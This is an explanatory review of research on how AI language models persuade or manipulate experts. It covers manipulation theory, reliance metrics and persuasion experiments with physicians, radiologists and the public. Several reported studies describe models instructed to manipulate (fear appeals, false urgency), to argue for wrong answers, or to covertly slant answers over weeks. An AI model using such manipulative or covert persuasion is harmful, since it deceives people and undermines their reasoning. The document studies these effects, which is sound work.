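# How AI systems can persuade or manipulate experts in scientific and technical communication

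## What it means to persuade an expert, and how it is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text to produce and respond to language. They can argue for a technical claim, explain it, supply citations for it and reword it for a different reader. Physicians, scientists, peer reviewers and consultants read such text at work, and some change their minds because of it. Research on this influence draws on computer science, psychology, medicine and philosophy.

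A physicist who doubts a proposed test for a theory might read a model's argument for the test and come to accept it. The argument is fluent, well organised and uses the right formalism, but that isn't enough to tell us whether her change of mind was a good one. Recent physics has a real case of a good change and one of a bad change.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI systems on research problems in theoretical physics. The graders first marked several answers by OpenAI's Astra model as wrong. When they reviewed the solutions with the experts who had supplied them, they found subtle errors in the experts' work. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in each of these cases.

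The other case began when the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose central idea he credits to GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. The idea was a criterion for whether nonlinear versions of quantum theory are compatible with relativity. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the criterion tests for a different property and cannot tell whether a theory is nonlinear. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he at first objected only that the paper answered a question physicists had settled 35 years earlier, and he added this more serious problem after a closer look. In The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu compared working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

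Both texts looked competent, and it took a second look at the physics to tell them apart. Judging the physicist's change of mind therefore requires asking both whether she moved toward the truth and what persuaded her. She could accept a correct result merely because the argument for it was long, and then she would be right only by luck.

### Persuasion, manipulation and framing

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good means or bad. Some writers define it more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits it to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The broad definition is more useful for reading experiments, which usually record whether people's beliefs or actions changed, but much less often why.

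Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, so that they cannot assess the reasons for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the rival accounts roughly into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family has trouble with some ordinary example. Nagging, for instance, is neither hidden nor deceptive.

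A person can manipulate someone into believing a true claim. Suppose a drug works, and a consultant who knows this wants a physician to prescribe it. He also knows of a sound trial that found no benefit, but leaves it out because he thinks she would give it too much weight. Everything he tells her is true, and so is his conclusion. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it is generally wrong, because the physician would want to weigh the missing trial herself. Breakey's definition excludes cases where she has compelling reason to expect omissions, as she would with a sales brochure, because she can then look elsewhere. A physician who asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence has no such warning, and she may not know what instructions its operator gave it.

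People can also argue sincerely for a false claim. If Hsu believed in the criterion when he published it, as authors normally do, then any reader he convinced came to a false belief through an open argument in which Oppenheim could find the fault. On many accounts, this is error but not manipulation. The philosopher Claudia Mills, for example, holds that manipulators know their reasons are bad. Others, including Jason Hanna, consider whether the reasons are in fact bad, a test that could count some honest mistakes as manipulation.

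This dispute is hard to resolve for language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model knowing that its reasons are bad. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by examining the text. They separate "process harm", the damage manipulation does to a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds, from "outcome harm", a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. To measure the process, they look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. When they told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use such cues in conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it a side to argue but no instruction to manipulate. Both versions influenced participants more than static information cards did, but the researchers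 found no significant difference between the two, which is a good reason to measure manipulation in the text separately from its effect on people.

Framing is the choice of wording, emphasis and order used to present a claim, without changing the evidence for it. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose surgery when they hear the survival rate. Every speaker has to frame a claim somehow, so framing alone can hardly be manipulation. Breakey's definition of manipulation excludes emphasis but includes burying a known objection in the fine print. The encyclopedia entry uses an analogy to show that some framing can still be wrong even though framing is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not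 excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door.

### How expert judgment differs from public opinion

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from studies of the general public, often on political questions. In what Simon describes as probably the largest public study, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An expert, unlike most of the public, already has training and experience in the field to which a disputed claim belongs.

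Experts have stronger prior beliefs than voters in an experiment, who may never have thought about the policy before. A cardiologist's view of a heart drug rests on years of patients and papers. Experts can also redo the calculation or pull up the trial, as the physicists did in both cases above, although checking takes longer than generating fluent text. For example, one problem in *TheoPhysEval* used notation that no human could have understood without first looking up a background paper.

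*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ability to check answers matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned whom to trust. A model that had always been right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When the researchers revealed nothing, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The first of these experiments used psychology undergraduates, so the percentages are weak evidence about specialists. The dependence on feedback may well carry over, but specialists vary widely in how much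 feedback they get, from dermatologists, who can have a biopsy result within days, to peer reviewers, who may never learn whether their scores were right.

Experts also rely on colleagues in adjacent specialties. An oncologist takes the pathologist's reading of a slide and the statistician's choice of model largely on trust, and she is closer to a layperson on those parts of an argument than on oncology. Experts' judgments also affect decisions such as diagnoses and review scores, so they have a reason to be careful that paid survey participants lack.

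Not all of these differences make experts harder to persuade, and the usual experiments cannot show which have the strongest effect. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used lay participants or crowd workers, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such results provide only a first guess about how physicians or physicists would respond.

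### Three measures of a changed mind

The simplest measure is a change in stated belief. Participants rate a claim from 0 to 100, read a text or have a conversation, and rate the claim again. This method detects small changes and works for questions with no agreed answer, which is why it is common in studies of political persuasion. Its weakness for technical claims is that a 10-point shift does not show whether the person moved toward the truth or away from it.

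Measuring persuasion by whether people change their answer after advice suits questions that have a correct answer. The participant commits to an answer, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it or a close variant. The first answer is essential because a physician who ends up agreeing with the AI might have held the same view before seeing its advice.

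Researchers can also test whether persuasion changes a real decision. After the usual belief ratings, Akbulut and colleagues gave all 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, a chance to act. Participants could sign a petition, stake a bonus payment on the investment strategy they had just chosen, or give up part of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. (Participants did not know that the petitions, investments and supplements were fictitious.) In the health task, the model instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences between two supplements than the information cards did, but the researchers found no significant effect on whether people would pay for a trial or consult an adviser.

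For specialists, the real decision would be a prescription or a publication, but no review board would let researchers introduce wrong advice into a patient's treatment to study the effect. Written cases with known answers are the practical substitute, but a physician may change an answer on a screen more readily than a patient's medication.

### Adoption of correct advice and resistance to incorrect advice

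Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people use advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing it with two rates, based on the four outcomes possible when the person and the AI initially disagree. They excluded cases of initial agreement because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
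|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Adopted correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted incorrect advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave in to incorrect advice |

The two rates follow directly:

**Adoption of correct advice** = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right)

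**Resistance to incorrect advice** = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Researchers often call the adoption rate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the resistance rate relative self-reliance (RSR). Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on adoption and 0 on resistance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

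An invented example shows why both are necessary. A radiologist and a model disagree on 100 scans, and the model is right on 80 of them. If she always defers to the model, her correct answers rise from 20 to 80, but her resistance is zero. Now suppose that she switches on 60 of the 80 scans where she was wrong and holds firm on 15 of the 20 where she was right. Both rates are 75%, so she is telling good advice from bad, but she ends with only 75 correct answers. Accuracy alone would therefore favour always deferring. Schemmer and colleagues do not treat high rates as sufficient either, and call reliance "appropriate" only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This radiologist does not meet that standard, because the model alone would get 80 right.

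In their own experiment, 200 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation adopted correct advice 30% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 72% of the time. The software was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the test cases so that half of its advice was wrong. Experimenters often need to include extra errors like this, because a good model makes too few to measure how well people resist them. Participants therefore get worse advice than they would at work, and may become more suspicious of it. Researchers have since applied the same two rates to specialists. For example, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46 physicians adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 64.6%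 of the time.

### How far an argument should move an expert

The two rates score final answers as right or wrong. They do not tell an expert how much to change her confidence when she reads an argument and cannot yet know the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a benchmark:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

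The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would offer this argument if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would offer the argument if the claim were false.

Say an expert gives a claim a probability of 0.2. Her odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the source is three times as likely to offer its argument when the claim is true as when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds should rise to 0.75, which is a probability of about 0.43. If the source is just as likely to offer the argument when the claim is false, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 0.2, however well written the argument is. If the source would argue for the claim with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the ratio is 1.5 and she should move to about 0.27.

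The danger is that she updates as if the source tracked the truth when it does not. If she treats a ratio of 1 as a ratio of 3, her probability rises to 0.43 without justification, and a second argument from the same source, treated the same way, raises it to 0.69. A strong prior slows this but does not stop it. A colleague who started at 0.02 would be at about 0.06 after the first argument.

With a language model the ratio is hard to know, because it depends on the prompt, and responses to different prompts can look much the same. A request for the best possible case for a claim will produce one whether or not the claim is true, while a neutral question about the evidence may produce an answer that tracks the truth to the extent that the model is accurate.

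An expert can improve the ratio by checking the argument. Suppose that a model writes equally fluent arguments for both sides, and that her check of the derivation passes 90% of the arguments for true claims and 30% of those for false ones. If the argument passes, the ratio is again 3, and she can justifiably raise her probability to 0.43. The whole increase comes from her check. She would gain nothing from a check that arguments for false claims pass as often as arguments for true ones, which is a real possibility when the claim belongs to a neighbouring specialty.

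People seem able to allow for a source's agenda when they know about it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game in which participants judged whether the average length of five hidden sticks was above five inches. A contestant who could see all five, and who openly stood to gain from one verdict, chose one stick to show them. About two thirds of the 723 participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick that only weakly favoured the contestant's side, they moved towards the opposite verdict, averaging 34.7 on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral. They reasoned, in effect, that a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. The remaining participants, who had no such expectation, averaged 50.1. But everyone in the game knew what the contestants wanted,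 whereas a specialist reading a model-written argument often cannot tell who prompted it or why.

### Weighing the argument or relying on cues

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, an influential account of how readers are persuaded in practice, without computing likelihood ratios. On the central route, a reader examines the argument itself and changes her mind if the reasons hold up. On the peripheral route, she relies on cues such as the length of the text or the apparent authority of its source. Which route dominates depends on whether she has the motivation and the ability to think the argument through. An expert usually has both in her own field, but she may have neither when she faces a deadline or when the argument depends on someone else's specialty.

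It can be reasonable to judge an argument by cues such as length, references and correct notation. Producing a long, well-referenced argument in correct notation used to take days of work and considerable knowledge, so its appearance carried some information about its quality. Language models can produce that appearance with little effort for both true and false claims, so its likelihood ratio moves toward 1, but readers continue to rely on it as before. *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim's worry about papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct".

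Some evidence suggests that people take a model's advice without much regard for its reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had a model defend its advice on everyday moral dilemmas with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than none at all, though absurd ones may have persuaded them less. The participants seem to have checked that the advice was good enough and then deferred to it. However, they were not specialists, and moral dilemmas differ greatly from technical claims. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used questions with correct answers, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Participants who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person likes to think hard, resisted best.

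## The volume and speed of argument

The best-supported explanation of why models persuade is that they quickly supply many relevant factual claims, though flattery may also help in a short conversation about a quiz question. The experiments behind this explanation tested the general public, so they give a baseline for experts but no direct evidence about them.

### What makes a model more persuasive

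*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. This is probably the large public study that Simon describes, although his participant count is lower. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for it. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

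Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive. In the method that worked, researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open models from Meta's Llama family, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations produced no measurable gain.

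Prompting raised the effect by up to 27%. The researchers compared eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. With that instruction, the model moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the more psychological strategies did worse than this basic instruction.

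Personalization and model scale, two widely feared factors, mattered less. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the participant added only 0.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by more than twice as much.

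The effective changes all increased the number of factual claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim counts accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between the experimental conditions. This correlation may not be causal, since an instruction to use facts may also change other things about a text. Newer models may also make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 checkable claims per message from a newer chatbot, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, using the same persuasion prompt and some of the same issues. The newer model is the obvious explanation, though nobody tested the two side by side.

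### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

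The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

In absolute terms, that is an increase from about one inaccurate claim per conversation to almost seven.

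The false claims do not seem to make the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, its error rate rose slightly, but it did not become more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 20 supporting facts for a position may run out of good ones, although the experiments did not test this explanation.

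Factual errors matter more for a technical reader than for a voter. A single error can invalidate a dosing recommendation or a proof, whereas a policy preference can still be sound if a few of the statistics behind it are wrong.

### Models against champion debaters

Human persuaders also use facts, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled ones could match AI models. Its four experiments compared models with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. The experts were the persuaders, and the 6,923 people they tried to persuade were ordinary online survey participants, so the result is not about persuading experts.

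Three of the experiments covered ten UK policy questions. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether the partner was a person or a model. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions by vote, did an average of eight hours of paid research beforehand, and could win up to £1,000. The tournament winners in the table had outperformed 1,154 online workers in a separate persuasion contest, and the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

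| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Persuasion tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by about one point to 9.7 points, the best human result in the project, but the rise was within the range of chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

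Coaching the debaters did not eliminate the AI's lead, but limiting the AI's message length and speed did. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. Conversations with the slower AI had as many turns as before, so a loss of interest does not explain the change. Because the researchers changed length and delay together, they could not determine how much each contributed.

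The same pattern held across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, where the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in their effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

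Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A scientist who spends years on a question has time to return to their earlier view, but a clinician who reads a persuasive case and prescribes that afternoon acts before the effect fades.

A flood of facts may also change what people think more than what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), attitudes changed most in the experimental conditions where people felt they had learned most, but perceived learning did not predict changes in behaviour. One of the fact-heavy prompts was among the best at shifting opinions and the worst at getting people to sign a petition. Facts that bear on an action can still move people to take it. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model that explained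 what a small donation would achieve raised giving to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. By analogy, a model might convince a physician that a drug is underrated without changing her prescriptions, unless its claims concern the patients she treats.

### Volume, relevance or confidence

Volume cannot fully explain why AI arguments persuade. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it, so persuasion generally meant moving people towards the truth. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. Most of that effect depended on evidence and reasoned argument, since belief fell by only 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without them. But when the researchers told the model to be as brief as possible,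 it used half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and belief fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as in the standard conversation.

That result is weaker evidence against the volume account than it seems. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. If each claim adds 0.3 points, as in the 2025 political experiments, removing eight or nine claims would reduce the effect by about 2.5 points, which the experiment would probably have missed. The two scales measure different things, so this is only a rough comparison. The experiment does show that a model can have a large effect without writing at length, provided that its claims answer the reader's own reasons. A specialist who explains her doubts to a model gives it the information it needs to do this.

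Confidence is another candidate. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people answer ten two-choice questions for money while a partner tried to influence them by chat. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned a bonus for success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. This makes it possible to separate help from harm:

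| | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Partner argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised scores more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered them more when it argued for incorrect ones. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 outperformed the earlier human persuaders only at misleading people.

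Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used harder vocabulary. But when Liu and colleagues analysed five language features together, word count did not explain a significant part of Claude's advantage. The only feature that did was the density of "maximizers", words such as "completely" or "totally" that express the greatest possible conviction. In the debater experiments, however, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not shrink its lead.

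The difference may come from the type of question. The answer to a trivia question depends on one fact, and once the persuader has stated it, they can add little except a show of certainty. Dozens of claims can bear on a policy question, and the same is true of disputes about whether a treatment works or a climate model is adequate. I therefore expect the volume of claims to matter more than tone in those disputes.

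Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz was about 13 points at the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, while people kept following it about as often when it argued for the right one. Among participants who had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, the share of questions on which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no similar drop for human persuaders. People seem to have learned from the cases they could judge for themselves, and a specialist should meet more of those cases than a quiz taker does.

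### Why the average difference is close to zero

One review of the evidence found no overall advantage for AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz study. They expressed the difference between models and human persuaders as Hedges' g, which counts in standard deviations. The average was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. In other words, models and people were about equally persuasive. (They could both be very persuasive and still produce a difference of zero.)

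Results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain, so the average conceals large differences. The search ended in May 2025, before the debater experiments, and several of the studies used GPT-3, which is now very old. More importantly, seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message. A person writing one message in advance can spend an hour on it and make it as long as the model's, so the model loses its advantage in speed. The volume account then predicts roughly the tie that the review found. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, topic and format together, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that this analysis may fit noise because it uses only twelve estimates.

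*This House Debates AI* (2026) reports similar results from formal debates between a model and human experts. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on evidence, originality or how convincing it was. Current models may be better than these results suggest, but the results give no evidence of a persuasive ability separate from the content of the arguments.

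*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment on low-volume persuasion, in which 3,160 US voters received a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, and those who did typically got about 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

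Most people rarely ask a chatbot about basic income. A pharmacologist who asks one to assess a disputed drug is closer to the second group, because she has started the long, focused conversation herself. The field result is more reassuring about a slant that a company quietly adds to answers on other subjects.

### From voters to specialists

Whether volume works on experts depends partly on why it works on anyone, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine the reason. Each claim may add a little information, in which case a cardiologist who already knows most of the claims should be persuaded less than a voter. A longer list may instead just improve the odds of including the one argument that a particular reader finds compelling. That could work on a cardiologist too, because nobody has read everything even in their own field. Or readers may take the peripheral route and treat the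 number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Experiments with the public suggest that knowing more about an issue only slightly reduces an AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. The more knowledgeable participants were well-informed members of the public rather than policy analysts. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had already heard many counterarguments changed their views about as much as everyone else.

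Specialists can spot weak claims, which is a reason for optimism. An oncologist will notice a survival rate twice as high as any trial has reported, and after catching that error she can discount the other claims, as the quiz takers did. She also knows which claims matter to the conclusion and which are padding. Training probably gives people some protection, though how much it gives in practice is an empirical question.

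The reason for pessimism is that checking a claim takes far longer than making one. Suppose a model argues that a cardiologist should move a group of patients to a different drug. It makes 20 factual claims, six of them false, which is close to the density and error rate of the most persuasive combination in the 2025 experiments. The model writes them in less than a minute. The times below are invented but plausible.

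| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Judge 12 familiar claims from memory, at 15 seconds each | 3 minutes |
| Look up the other 8, at 6 minutes each | 48 minutes |
| Full check | 51 minutes |

If she has ten minutes between patients, she can judge the familiar claims and look up one more. That leaves seven unchecked, about two of which are false if the errors are spread evenly. If the argument depends on kidney physiology and she has to look up all 20 claims, checking them takes two hours. If she challenges one claim and the model replies with five new ones, checking those takes another half hour.

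She can check a random sample instead of every claim. Looking up three of the 20 claims takes 18 minutes and gives her a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six false ones. Finding one would be a good reason to distrust the rest. The odds are worse with a more accurate model. If only three of the 20 claims are false, her chance of finding one drops to 40%, and an argument with three false claims can still be badly wrong.

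It is usually better to check the two or three claims on which the conclusion depends. This takes 12 to 18 minutes, and expertise helps most here because an outsider may not know which claims those are. Even so, this tests only what the model wrote, and all 20 claims could be correct even if the model left out a trial.

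## Whether expertise and training protect

When a model argues for something false, an expert is helped not only by having firmer prior opinions than a voter or a quiz taker, but also by knowing how claims in her field tend to go wrong. Physicians, for instance, rely on "illness scripts", which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes as compiled knowledge of what predisposes people to a disease, how it develops and how it presents. A wrong diagnosis often conflicts with part of the script, and a physician who knows the script can notice the conflict.

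Expertise is narrow, and people tend to consult a model about things they don't know. A family doctor who asks about an unusual rash knows less about it than about the conditions she usually treats. Confidence can also make her less careful, because she has less reason to check an argument if she believes she would notice a bad one.

Knowledge also makes it easier to rationalise wrong advice. Suppose a model wrongly suggests a blood clot in the lung for a breathless patient who has pneumonia. A physician knows that clots can also cause fever, chest pain and a fast pulse, so she can explain away the signs that should have made her doubt the suggestion. A layperson could not do this. These mechanisms are plausible, but researchers have mostly measured whether experts follow wrong advice and have much less often studied why they do.

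### Physicians and laypeople judging skin conditions

The best evidence that expertise protects comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The study tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin with and without advice from an image classifier. For some participants, OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote an explanation of the classifier's diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis was right. The others saw either the diagnosis alone or a visual explanation.

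Laypeople decided whether a mole was melanoma or harmless, while physicians typed in their top three diagnoses for photographs that covered 34 conditions. The table includes only the physicians' first choices. The changes are for participants who saw GPT-4V's explanations.

| | Laypeople | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI (whole group) | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Change when the AI was right | +13.4 points | about +22 points |
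| Change when the AI was wrong | −21.1 points | no detectable change |

(The 22 points are a calculation. These physicians gained 17.7 points overall, and the classifier was right on about 79% of the cases.)

Laypeople followed the AI's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while physicians seem to have benefited from the right ones without being misled by the wrong ones. Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the AI's reasons against it, whereas laypeople use those reasons to form an opinion.

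However, stable accuracy doesn't show that physicians resisted the wrong advice, because their first answers were rarely right on cases where the classifier was wrong. About half of the physicians answered before they saw any advice, and each of them met two or three wrong suggestions. If they were right on 11.5% of those cases, the whole study contains only about 22 cases where wrong advice could observably turn a right answer into a wrong one, spread over four kinds of explanation. On the remaining cases the physician's first answer was already wrong, so swapping it for the AI's wrong diagnosis did not change the accuracy figure.

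The physicians' confidence ratings are better evidence that knowledge mattered. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With GPT-4V's explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, and the improvement held when the advice was wrong. Physicians may have adopted some wrong diagnoses, but they seem to have been less sure of those than of correct ones.

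Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was about seven percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, concludes that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". This conclusion is too strong, because the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A student who ignored the AI, but made her own mistakes on the two or three cases where it was wrong, would count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been the least accurate without AI.

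Physicians also seem less likely to defer to an AI if they form their own opinion before seeing its answer. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the diagnosis and GPT-4V's explanation first than when they answered first. This is only weak evidence, since the study's eight groups had about 19 physicians each and the difference amounts to three or four people.

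### Experienced radiologists

An older experiment is less reassuring, although it did not involve a language model. In this 2023 study, which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

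| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested such a product only on cases it handles well would not see what experience contributes. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged over half of the images. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so some of each group's gap in performance may come from the help that good advice gave. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment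 shows that long experience does not make radiologists immune to wrong suggestions, but it does not establish how often they would make such errors at work.

An AI can also mislead a specialist by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was very small, and the researchers had added extra errors. Still, a missing warning is harder to challenge than a wrong one because there is no claim to check.

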